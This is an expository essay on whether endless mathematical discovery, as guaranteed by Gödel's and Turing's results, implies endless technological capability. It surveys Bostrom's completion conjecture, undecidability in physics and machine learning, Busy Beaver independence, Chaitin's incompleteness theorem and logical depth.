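# Whether Endless Mathematical and Computational Discovery Means Endless Technological Capability

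## The question, and the results in logic it starts from

In the 1930s the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that no fixed list of axioms is enough to prove every truth about the whole numbers, and that no single mechanical procedure answers every mathematical question correctly. However long people work on mathematics, there will be truths left to find. Much of technology rests on mathematics, which raises the question of whether technological capability is endless too.

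A power, or capability, is a task that an agent or a civilization can reliably carry out, such as sorting a list or reading an encrypted message. A civilization that gained capabilities forever would keep finding new medicines and weapons, which matters to anyone hoping for existential security, meaning that the total remaining risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Opinions differ on whether such growth will continue. The physicist Freeman Dyson took Gödel's theorem as a reason to think that science will never run out of things to discover. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no alien civilizations, explores the opposite idea, that technology levels off and that aliens may have fairly mundane machines. It cites, as part of its evidence, the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. But that fall reflects how much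 energy people want, and is weak evidence of how much they could learn to use.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the best-known statement of where technology ends up if research never stops. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", someone will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

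Technology here has the broad meaning Bostrom gives it, which covers all the useful information that people can pass on through culture. Language, machine guns, double-entry bookkeeping and sorting algorithms all qualify. The knowledge of how to build a tractor also counts, but a particular tractor does not. On this definition, a useful new algorithm is a new technology once one person can explain it to another, even if nothing has been manufactured.

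The conjecture rests on the idea that neglected technologies become easier to develop as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. If so, research funding changes the order in which capabilities arrive but has little effect on which ones eventually arrive. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other areas.

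The words "important basic" matter a great deal. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, leaves them out and has the conjecture cover every capability that physics allows. That version is almost certainly false because, as the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development*, the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. A design with 100 places, each holding one of ten kinds of part, has 10<sup>100</sup> versions, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting. On his reading, what matters is whether an advanced civilization has all the significant capabilities, or could get a missing one if it needed to.

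Bostrom's statement of the conjecture leaves open whether the list of important basic capabilities is finite. In a footnote he compares the space of capabilities to a box with a "large but finite" volume, and research to sand poured into it. If the pouring continues, the box fills, wherever the first piles land. He offers no argument that the volume is finite. If the list is infinite, the conjecture could still hold in the sense that every capability is obtained at some date, but there might be no date by which all of them had been obtained. This affects Bostrom's idea of technological maturity, which he defined in later work as having capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved, in both economic productivity and control over nature. A civilization can get close to a maximum only if there is one, or at least a ceiling that further gains approach ever more slowly.

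### Algorithms, Turing machines and running time

An algorithm is a list of definite steps that someone could follow without judgment or insight, like the school method for long division. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this idea exact by comparing a person calculating on paper to a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square together determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The Entscheidungsproblem is the mathematician David Hilbert's challenge to find a mechanical test for whether a statement follows logically from given axioms. Turing showed that no such test exists.

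One of Turing's first examples has four states. In state A the machine prints 0, steps right and enters state B. In B it steps right again and enters C, where it prints 1, steps right and enters D. In D it steps right and goes back to A. It therefore prints 0, 1, 0, 1 on alternate squares forever. Turing argued that operations this simple include everything a person does when computing a number. Another reason to accept his definition of computability is that Gödel and the logician Alonzo Church defined it quite differently around the same time, and all the definitions proved to cover the same functions. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine from a written description of it.

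A machine that can do a job may still take far too long to do it. Computer scientists therefore study how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, which they call *n*, and they usually ignore constant factors. An algorithm that compares every item in a list with every other takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and one that examines every triple takes about *n*<sup>3</sup>. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the *n*<sup>2</sup> algorithm would process a list of a million items in about 17 minutes, while the *n*<sup>3</sup> algorithm would need about 32 years. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would need about 40 trillion years for a list of only 100 items.

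A theoretically important reduction in the exponent can have little practical effect. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers had long assumed that no algorithm could solve it with an exponent below 2. An algorithm in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) lowered the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that change by itself saves about 1 percent of the steps.

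### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes, to show what a general method would make possible. It is easy to write a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds an exception. Anyone who could tell whether that program halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

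No general method can determine whether any given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever; if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

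Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor this proof appears in his 1936 paper, where machines are designed to run forever. Turing did prove that no algorithm can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to credit Turing, with that qualification.

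The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Algorithms can still answer correctly in many cases, and people often prove that a particular program halts.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer must be able to check whether a string of symbols is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. The standard example is ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, which is stronger than ordinary mathematics requires.

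The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the two results roughly as follows. The first theorem is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor refuted in the system. Such statements are called independent of the system. The second theorem is that such a system, if it includes slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's original proof of the first theorem required a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

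The first theorem follows quickly from the halting problem. Let F be a formal system that can express statements about whether programs halt, and suppose F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If F were also complete, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through all strings of symbols in order of length until it found either a proof in F that the given program halts or a proof that it never does. The search would always end because F is complete, and the answer would be right because F is sound. But no program can solve the halting problem, so F is incomplete.

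Aaronson's short version of this argument assumes only that F is consistent, which is not quite enough, because a system can prove a falsehood without ever contradicting itself. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, makes the stronger condition explicit and then gets rid of it with a program that Aaronson also uses. Call it B. Given a program *p*, B searches for proofs in F about whether *p* halts on its own text, and then does the opposite of what it finds. A proof that *p* runs forever makes B stop, and a proof that *p* halts sends B into a loop. Now run B on itself:

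- If B finds a proof that B runs forever, it stops. F can follow any finite computation step by step, so F also proves that B stops.
- If B finds a proof that B stops, it goes into a loop. F can follow that too, so F also proves that B runs forever.

In both cases F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains neither proof, which means B runs forever and F cannot prove that it does.

The argument about B assumed that F is consistent, and F is strong enough to formalize that argument. If F could prove its own consistency, it could therefore prove that B runs forever. Since it cannot, F cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

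The first theorem concerns proof within one system at a time, and any statement becomes provable in a system that adopts it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to take the theorem to mean, as people often do, that there are truths nobody can ever prove. But adding axioms in this way never removes the limit. If we add to F the axiom that F is consistent, we get a stronger system that, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency. Set theory can prove it, but proving the consistency of set theory takes something stronger still, such as axioms asserting that much larger infinities exist. At each step, mathematicians have to trust more than they did before.

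Some mathematical theories are complete, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Euclidean geometry in its standard logical form. For each, an algorithm can settle every question that can be stated in the theory's terms.

### From endless truths to endless powers

The inference from endless truths to endless and dangerous powers has five links:

1. There are always new mathematical truths.
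2. People, or their machines, can reach them.
3. Some of them are useful.
4. The useful ones open new tasks, and do not merely improve the way people do old ones.
5. Some of the new tasks are dangerous.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems bear mainly on the first link. An endless supply of truths is easy to get without them, since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on already provide one. The theorems show that no fixed method delivers all the truths there are. The other links need their own arguments. They refer to "some" truths, which could mean a finite number even if the stock of truths is infinite. There might be only a million useful ones, for example. For powers to be endless, there must be no end to the useful truths, or to the ones that open new tasks. Danger does not require an endless supply, because a single discovery could be enough to do terrible harm. Sandberg worries that a few of the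 technologies on the list may be world-ending, which could be true even if the list is finite.

"New" also has four meanings that are easy to confuse. A new truth is a statement that someone has established for the first time, such as that a certain program never halts, whether or not it is useful. Better performance means doing an old task faster, more cheaply or more accurately, such as sorting a million names in 20 million steps instead of a trillion. A new task is one that nobody could reliably do before, such as reading messages in a cipher that no one had broken. A new kind of capability is a class of tasks that one type of machine or method makes possible, as the programmable computer did when earlier machines could only add.

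Whether a speedup counts as better performance or a new capability depends on who is doing the work. If a discovery cuts a computation from 32 years to 17 minutes, the task is still the same, but a small firm gains a new capability, because no firm can sell an answer that takes 32 years to arrive. A government with 10,000 computers could already have had the answer in a little over a day, if the work divides evenly among them, so the discovery only saves it computing resources.

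The number of tasks also depends on how finely they are divided. If sorting 1,000 names and sorting 1,001 names are separate tasks, the list of tasks is infinite even if no one discovers anything. Bostrom's phrase "important basic capabilities" presumably excludes such trivial variants, but he gives no rule for how finely to divide capabilities. Depending on the division, a finite set of basic capabilities is compatible with an endless list of tasks, and with performance that improves forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

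## Whether unprovable statements ever matter in practice

Gödel's theorem guarantees that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from whatever axioms people have adopted, but it does not imply that anyone outside mathematics will ever need to settle one. Freeman Dyson and the logician Solomon Feferman argued about this in The New York Review of Books in 2004. In a review of a book by the physicist Brian Greene, Dyson had argued that physics must be inexhaustible because pure mathematics is inexhaustible and the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules for doing mathematics.

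Feferman agreed that a theory of physics containing arithmetic would leave some statements of higher arithmetic undecided, but he said its laws about space, time, mass and charge could still be complete. He added that all the mathematics physicists apply fits inside ZFC, with "not the least shred of evidence" that they need anything stronger. He thought a different kind of inexhaustibility mattered much more in practice. A system of axioms like ZFC has infinitely many provable consequences, and people have only ever proved finitely many of them. In his view, progress depends mostly on ingenuity with principles mathematicians already accept.

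In his reply, Dyson thanked Feferman for the explanation and conceded that the case for endless science does not depend on Gödel, but he still held that science is endless.

In *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems*, Feferman (1997) conjectured that a system called W, which is far weaker than ZFC, can formalize all or almost all of the mathematics that scientists apply. W can express facts about real numbers and functions, but any statement about whole numbers that it proves can also be proved in Peano arithmetic. The evidence comes from rebuilding applied mathematics in W piece by piece, so a future application could still need a stronger system.

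Other logicians and philosophers had objected to Dyson two months earlier, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Martin Davis (2004), in *Re: Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, pointed out that a theory of everything would still be one even if some of its consequences were hard to derive. Newton's law of gravitation fully specifies how three bodies attract one another, and nobody considers it incomplete because their motion is very hard to predict. Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, doubted that the undecidable statements have testable consequences. His example was the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could.

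### Finite statements that outrun the axioms

The statement Gödel constructed in his proof was artificial, and the continuum hypothesis is about infinite sets. Statements about ordinary whole numbers would be a better test. The best-known example comes from the mathematician Reuben Goodstein. He starts with a number and writes it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. He replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. He then writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1 again, repeating the process with a higher base each time.

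Starting from 3, the sequence is short:

- In base 2, 3 is 2 + 1. Replacing the 2 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3.
- In base 3, this is just one 3. Replacing it gives 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again.
- In base 4, 3 is a single digit with no 4 to replace. From here each step only subtracts 1, which gives 2, 1 and 0.

The values are therefore 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2<sup>2</sup>, the first step gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1, or 26. The next values are 41, 60, 83 and 109. This sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

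Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0 by replacing the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. The number 4, which is 2<sup>2</sup>, becomes ω<sup>ω</sup>, and 26, which is 2 × 3<sup>2</sup> + 2 × 3 + 2, becomes ω<sup>2</sup>·2 + ω·2 + 2. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence of numbers must reach 0.

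In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number, such as 4, ends. But the general theorem implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) also explains that the strength of a set of axioms limits how fast a computable function can grow if those axioms are to prove that it gives an answer for every input. The lengths of Goodstein's sequences grow too fast for Peano arithmetic to prove that every sequence ends.

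Paris and Leo Harrington had found a similar example in 1977. Ramsey's theorem implies that if someone colors every pair of numbers from 1 to *N* red or blue, and *N* is large enough, there will be a set of ten numbers whose pairs are all the same color. The same is true for sets of other sizes, for more colors, and for triples or larger groups instead of pairs. Paris and Harrington also required the set to have at least as many members as its smallest number, so {3, 8, 20} could qualify but {4, 8, 20} could not. The theorem remains true with this condition, but the required *N* grows so quickly that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement.

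ZFC proves both theorems easily, so neither gives mathematicians a reason to adopt new axioms. The logician Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for finite statements that ZFC cannot prove, and that can be proved only by assuming that extremely large infinities, called large cardinals, exist. One of his statements is about order-invariant graphs, which are networks whose points are lists of numbers and whose links depend only on how the numbers compare in size. Friedman has not published his proof that this statement needs large cardinals. Even if it does, he designed it for that purpose rather than finding it in an application.

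### How small an unprovable program can be

Any statement that a computer could refute by finding a counterexample, such as Goldbach's conjecture, can be turned into a program that searches for one. The size of the smallest program whose behavior ZFC cannot settle therefore roughly measures how close unprovability comes to ordinary computing.

Researchers measure this with the Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before halting, when started on a blank tape. Machines that run forever are excluded. No algorithm can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for these machines. Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could run an *n*-state machine for that many steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would.

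The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves it with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The proof reduces the problem to 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a loop.

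BB(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it would require solving a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about the result of repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule to a number. BB(6) is known to exceed a tower of powers 10<sup>10<sup>10…</sup></sup> whose height is itself too large to write out.

At some larger number of states, ZFC can no longer determine the Busy Beaver number. The usual way to show this is to build a machine that checks every possible proof in ZFC and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, used Friedman's statement about graphs instead and needed 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432. It fell four more times in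 October 2026, twice with help from ChatGPT, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* now lists a 215-state machine that Vladimir Reshetnikov found on October 21 as the record. Since the proof for five states uses only methods available in ZFC, the smallest such machine has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot determine even BB(20).

Reshetnikov's machine has 215 states and two symbols, and therefore only 430 instructions, so even a very short program can behave in a way that ZFC cannot settle. But the only thing anyone could learn from this machine is whether set theory contains a contradiction. Anyone who wanted to know whether it would halt within the next hour could run it for an hour.

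### Materials and machine learning

Physics and machine learning supply examples that look much closer to engineering. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) studied the spectral gap, which is the difference in energy between a quantum material's lowest state and the next one up. Whether this gap exists strongly affects how the material behaves at low temperatures, including whether it undergoes certain phase transitions. They described materials for which the undecidable statement is about the spectral gap itself, whereas Feferman had placed the undecidable statements in higher arithmetic, away from the physics.

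Their materials are square grids of particles, in which each particle interacts only with its neighbors and the interactions are the same everywhere. The construction turns the halting problem into a question about energy:

1. The digits of one number in the description of the interactions encode an input *n* for a universal Turing machine.
2. The lowest-energy state of the grid contains a record of the whole computation on that input.
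3. A pattern of tiles that never repeats divides the grid into squares of many sizes, and each square has its own copy of the computation.
4. Every copy that reaches the halting state adds a little energy. On a large enough grid these contributions add up and open a gap.

The material has a gap if the machine halts on *n* and no gap if it runs forever. So no algorithm can tell which materials of this type have a gap. It also follows that any consistent list of axioms leaves the question unsettled for at least one particular material.

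Cubitt and colleagues count a material as gapped if the energy difference stays above some fixed amount as the grid grows without limit. But every real sample has a finite number of particles, and a computer could in principle calculate the energies of a finite grid to any desired accuracy, though this might take impossibly long. The result still has some practical relevance, because physicists cannot tell from a grid too small to hold the whole computation whether the machine would eventually halt. Their extrapolations from small simulations to large samples can therefore be badly wrong.

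The construction also needs precisely tuned interactions. Cubitt and Perez-Garcia, with Johannes Bausch and Angelo Lucia, later proved a version of the theorem for chains of particles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that adding one extra term to each particle's energy, however weak, makes the question decidable for that family of chains. A computer then only has to check chains up to a certain length, which depends on the term's strength. Some other small disturbances leave the undecidability intact, and the proof does not cover grids. But real materials always have imperfections, so an effect that such a weak change can remove would be hard to find in a laboratory.

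In the machine learning example, a website might want to pick a finite set of possible visitors that will probably include the next one, knowing only who has visited before. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, represents visitors as points on the real number line and asks whether any learning method could always do nearly as well as possible from a sample of fixed size. Such a method exists if the continuum hypothesis is true, but not if there are infinitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers. ZFC cannot settle which is true, so it cannot settle whether the problem is learnable.

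This independence disappears on a real computer. If each visitor is a 64-bit number, there are only about 18 quintillion possible visitors, and the finite set of all of them is certain to include the next one. The learning method in the theorem is also a mathematical function that need not be computable. The mathematician K. P. Hart makes this objection in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019), arguing that the problem is not really undecidable because no algorithm solves it in any case. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) likewise distinguishes between independence from a set of axioms and undecidability by a Turing machine.

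The result does affect learning theory. For yes-or-no classification, a number called the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of possible rules is, determines whether learning is possible. Ben-David and colleagues showed that no comparable finite measure can exist for their more general problem. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) gives another example, a class of rules whose VC dimension is only two, and cites independence results for several other learning problems. These results limit the general theories researchers can hope for, but they don't prevent anyone from building a learning system that works on finite data.

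### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

The examples so far are statements that some set of axioms cannot prove at all. New axioms could also help with statements that the old ones can prove, by making the proofs much shorter. Feferman's conjecture about W doesn't rule this out, because it is about which theorems have proofs, not how long the proofs are. If a theorem's shortest proof in W had more symbols than the universe has atoms, no one working only in W could prove it.

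Some theorems can be proved in a given formal system only by proofs too long to write down. Let F be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let S be the statement "S has no proof in F with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols". If S had a proof that short, S would be false, and F could prove that by checking the proof. F would then prove both S and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do, so S is true. F can prove S by checking that no string of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols is a proof of S, but every proof of S in F has at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols. Anyone who accepts the consistency of F as an axiom can use this reasoning to prove S in a few pages.

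Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. A modern form covers any system F of this sort and any axiom G that F cannot prove. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorem of F has a proof of length *k* when G is added, but its shortest proof in F alone is longer than *f*(*k*).

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument for this in 1971. Suppose some computable *f* limited the savings. For any statement P, the statement "G or P" has a short proof from G, whose length is easy to calculate. If F alone also proved "G or P", its shortest proof would be no longer than *f* allows, so a computer could check whether F proves it by searching all proofs up to that length. But F proves "G or P" exactly when P follows from F together with the negation of G. The computer could therefore decide what follows from a consistent system that includes arithmetic,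 and no algorithm can do that.

This is the strongest reason to think that new axioms might someday matter in practice, because it applies to theorems that people could already prove in principle. But it only guarantees that some theorems become much easier to prove, and S has no practical use. Mathematicians already benefit from the effect whenever they work in ZFC instead of Peano arithmetic.

No known engineering result has needed an axiom beyond ZFC. This may be partly because engineers can use a method before anyone has proved that it works. A new axiom can make people more confident in an algorithm, but the algorithm gives the same outputs whether or not they accept the axiom.

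Perhaps the closest an unprovable statement has come to mattering in practice is in the set theorist Richard Laver's work on operations that satisfy the rule *a*(*bc*) = (*ab*)(*ac*). In 1992, Laver showed that an algorithm can decide whether this rule makes two expressions equal, but his proof assumed I3, one of the strongest large-cardinal axioms proposed. Within a few years, Patrick Dehornoy found a proof that needed no such axiom. Even before then, people could have used the algorithm without believing in I3.

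## Whether most mathematical truths are useless

Unprovable statements may rarely matter in practice because mathematical truths in general rarely do. Nearly all mathematical truths might be like a record of coin tosses, with no pattern and no use. In that case, people could discover new truths forever without gaining new technological capabilities.

Mathematicians make this argument exact by measuring how much pattern a string of symbols contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as the record itself. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits to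 the program.

Counting shows that nearly all strings are as patternless as coin tosses. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but the number of programs at least ten bits shorter is only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*n*−10</sup>, which is less than 2<sup>*n*−9</sup>. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, can be shortened by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by twenty or more.

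### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that this lack of pattern can almost never be proved in particular cases. For every consistent formal system *F* that includes enough arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that *F* cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than *L*. Yet all but finitely many strings do have a complexity greater than *L*, because there are only finitely many programs of *L* bits or fewer.

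Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, presents the proof as a version of the Berry paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twelve words". That phrase names the number in eleven words. Chaitin's version uses a program that searches the proofs in F for one showing that some string has complexity above a million bits, then prints that string. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long. If it found such a proof, the string it printed would have complexity of at most 10,000 bits. F could prove this too, because it can prove what the program prints, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no such proof.

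Anyone can toss a coin two million times to produce an example of a truth that F cannot prove. The resulting string almost certainly has a complexity above a million, but F cannot prove that it does.

### Omega

Chaitin also defined a number, Omega, whose digits are just as patternless but contain a great deal of information. Omega is the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit eventually halts. Calude and Chaitin, in *What Is . . . a Halting Probability?*, define it for languages in which no program is the beginning of a longer one. The probability of tossing a particular program of *k* bits is then 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, and Omega is the sum of these probabilities for all the programs that halt. If only three programs halted, with lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32, which is 0.01101 in binary.

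Someone who knew the first *n* bits of Omega could solve the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits:

1. Run all programs side by side, starting a new one at each round.
2. Whenever a program of *k* bits halts, add 2<sup>−*k*</sup> to a running total.
3. Stop when the total reaches the number formed by the first *n* bits of Omega.

Any program of *n* bits or fewer that is still running will never halt, because if it did, it would add at least 2<sup>−*n*</sup> to the total and push it above Omega.

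Calude and Chaitin report that, in one programming language, 7,780 bits of Omega would be enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, because they would show whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever halts. The physicist Charles Bennett, quoted in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017), wrote that Omega embodies "an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space". Martin Gardner based a popular article on this idea.

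Nobody can compute many of these bits. Any program that outputs the first *n* bits must be about *n* bits long, and a theory that proves what they are needs about *n* bits of axioms. Researchers have found the first 40 bits for one language. Even knowing 10,000 bits would be of little practical help, because the procedure above takes far too long. Its running time grows faster than any computable function of *n*, according to *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*.

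A lack of pattern therefore does not show that a truth is useless. The first 10,000 bits of Omega are immensely informative, yet they would pass every test for randomness, just as a useless record of coin tosses would.

Shen proved that random facts are, in a precise sense, useless. Suppose arithmetic proves that at most one string in a million, among those of a certain length, lacks some property, such as high complexity. We pick a string by tossing coins and add the axiom that it has the property. This axiom is almost certainly true, and arithmetic may be unable to prove it. But if arithmetic cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, the chance that the new axiom will help is at most one in a million. If the conjecture followed from the axiom for more than one string in a million, arithmetic could prove that at least one of those strings has the property, and so could already prove the conjecture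 without the axiom.

But Shen also showed that axioms stating the complexity of every string would together prove every true statement that some program never halts. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) proves that one such axiom for each length is enough, if the strings are specially chosen. The value of these facts comes from the choice of strings, which no algorithm can make.

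Random axioms might also shorten proofs. A computer can check whether two complicated polynomials are equal by comparing their values at a random point, because different polynomials rarely agree there. Shen's rules allow an axiom stating that if the two polynomials agree at the chosen point, they agree everywhere. If ordinary proofs could always replace proofs of this kind without becoming much longer, then NP and PSPACE would be the same class of problems, which most computer scientists believe is false.

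### How common unprovable truths are

The argument that most mathematical truths are useless starts from a count of strings, which shows that nearly all of them are patternless. Nearly every statement of the form "this string has a complexity of at least half its length" is therefore true. By Chaitin's theorem, a given theory can prove only finitely many of these statements, and it is hard to think of a use for the rest.

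Calude and Jürgensen went further in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, claiming that as sentences get longer, the share of true sentences that a theory can prove falls to zero, while the share of all sentences that are true stays above some fixed level. They scored each sentence by subtracting its length from the length of the shortest program that prints it. Their proof depends on the claim that a theory's theorems never score above a certain limit.

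Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, showed that this claim fails. If a sentence S scores far above the limit, then the sentence "if 0 ≠ 0, then S" also scores above it, because it is only slightly longer and about as hard to print. But every theory proves this second sentence, because anything follows from a contradiction.

The same trick refutes the claim about shares. To show that many sentences are true, Calude and Jürgensen used sentences of the form "string *x* has complexity above *m*", where *x* can be any string. Adding "0 = 0 or" to the front of each makes it provable and lengthens it by only a few symbols, so these provable sentences make up at least a fixed share of all sentences, however long the sentences are. Shipman (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, had made the same point about the usual ways of writing Peano arithmetic.

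In a notation that lets sentences contain any string directly, a fixed share of sentences are true but unprovable, and another fixed share are provable. The provable share is little evidence that mathematics is useful, because a sentence that begins "0 = 0 or" is useless even though it has a proof.

Chaitin (1982) drew a broader conclusion from his theorem in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*. He argued that a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms used to prove it, and that incompleteness is therefore natural and widespread. If he were right, mathematicians would have to keep adding axioms to learn anything much more complex than the axioms they already have.

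Several logicians and philosophers rejected this interpretation. As Salehi recounts, Michiel van Lambalgen argued in 1989 that the complexity of axioms is not a good measure of their information. Don Fallis pointed out in 1996 that a set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, but only finitely many sentences are less complex than the axioms, so nearly all of the theorems are more complex than the axioms. Peano arithmetic, for example, proves *n* + 1 = 1 + *n* for every number *n*, including numbers with a million patternless digits.

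Panu Raatikainen objected that the limit *L* in Chaitin's theorem depends heavily on the programming language, which makes it a poor measure of a theory's strength. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin suggested measuring the progress of mathematics by how many bits of Omega people can determine, but this measure also depends on the language. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* describes languages for which ZFC cannot determine any bits beyond an initial run of 1s, yet mathematicians have made the same progress whichever language they use to define Omega.

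Chaitin had partly retreated by 1992, when he wrote that a theory may prove theorems more complex than its axioms but cannot show that it has done so. Salehi points out that this claim follows from the original theorem and is much weaker than the principle Chaitin started with. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, tried to vindicate Chaitin's interpretation, but he described his result as significantly weaker than the full principle. Chaitin's theorem is sound, but it limits only what a theory can prove about the complexity of particular strings, not how many useful theorems follow from the axioms people already have.

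### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to value, because a string of coin tosses scores higher than a textbook of the same length. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett instead proposed measuring logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a short description. He again imagines programs written by coin tosses. An object has a depth of at least *t* steps if programs that finish within *t* steps account for only a tiny part of the total probability of producing it.

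A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that contains them can print them quickly and no other program that prints them is much shorter. The second million digits of pi might be deep. They look random, but a short program can compute them by working through the first million. No equally short program is known to do it quickly, though nobody has proved that none exists.

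This seems closer to what makes a mathematical result valuable. A table of solutions to a hard problem saves its owner the work of computing them, even if the problem takes one line to state. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz call an infinite sequence weakly useful if access to it makes it possible to compute a substantial class of computable sequences within a single computable time limit. They proved in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that every weakly useful sequence is deep.

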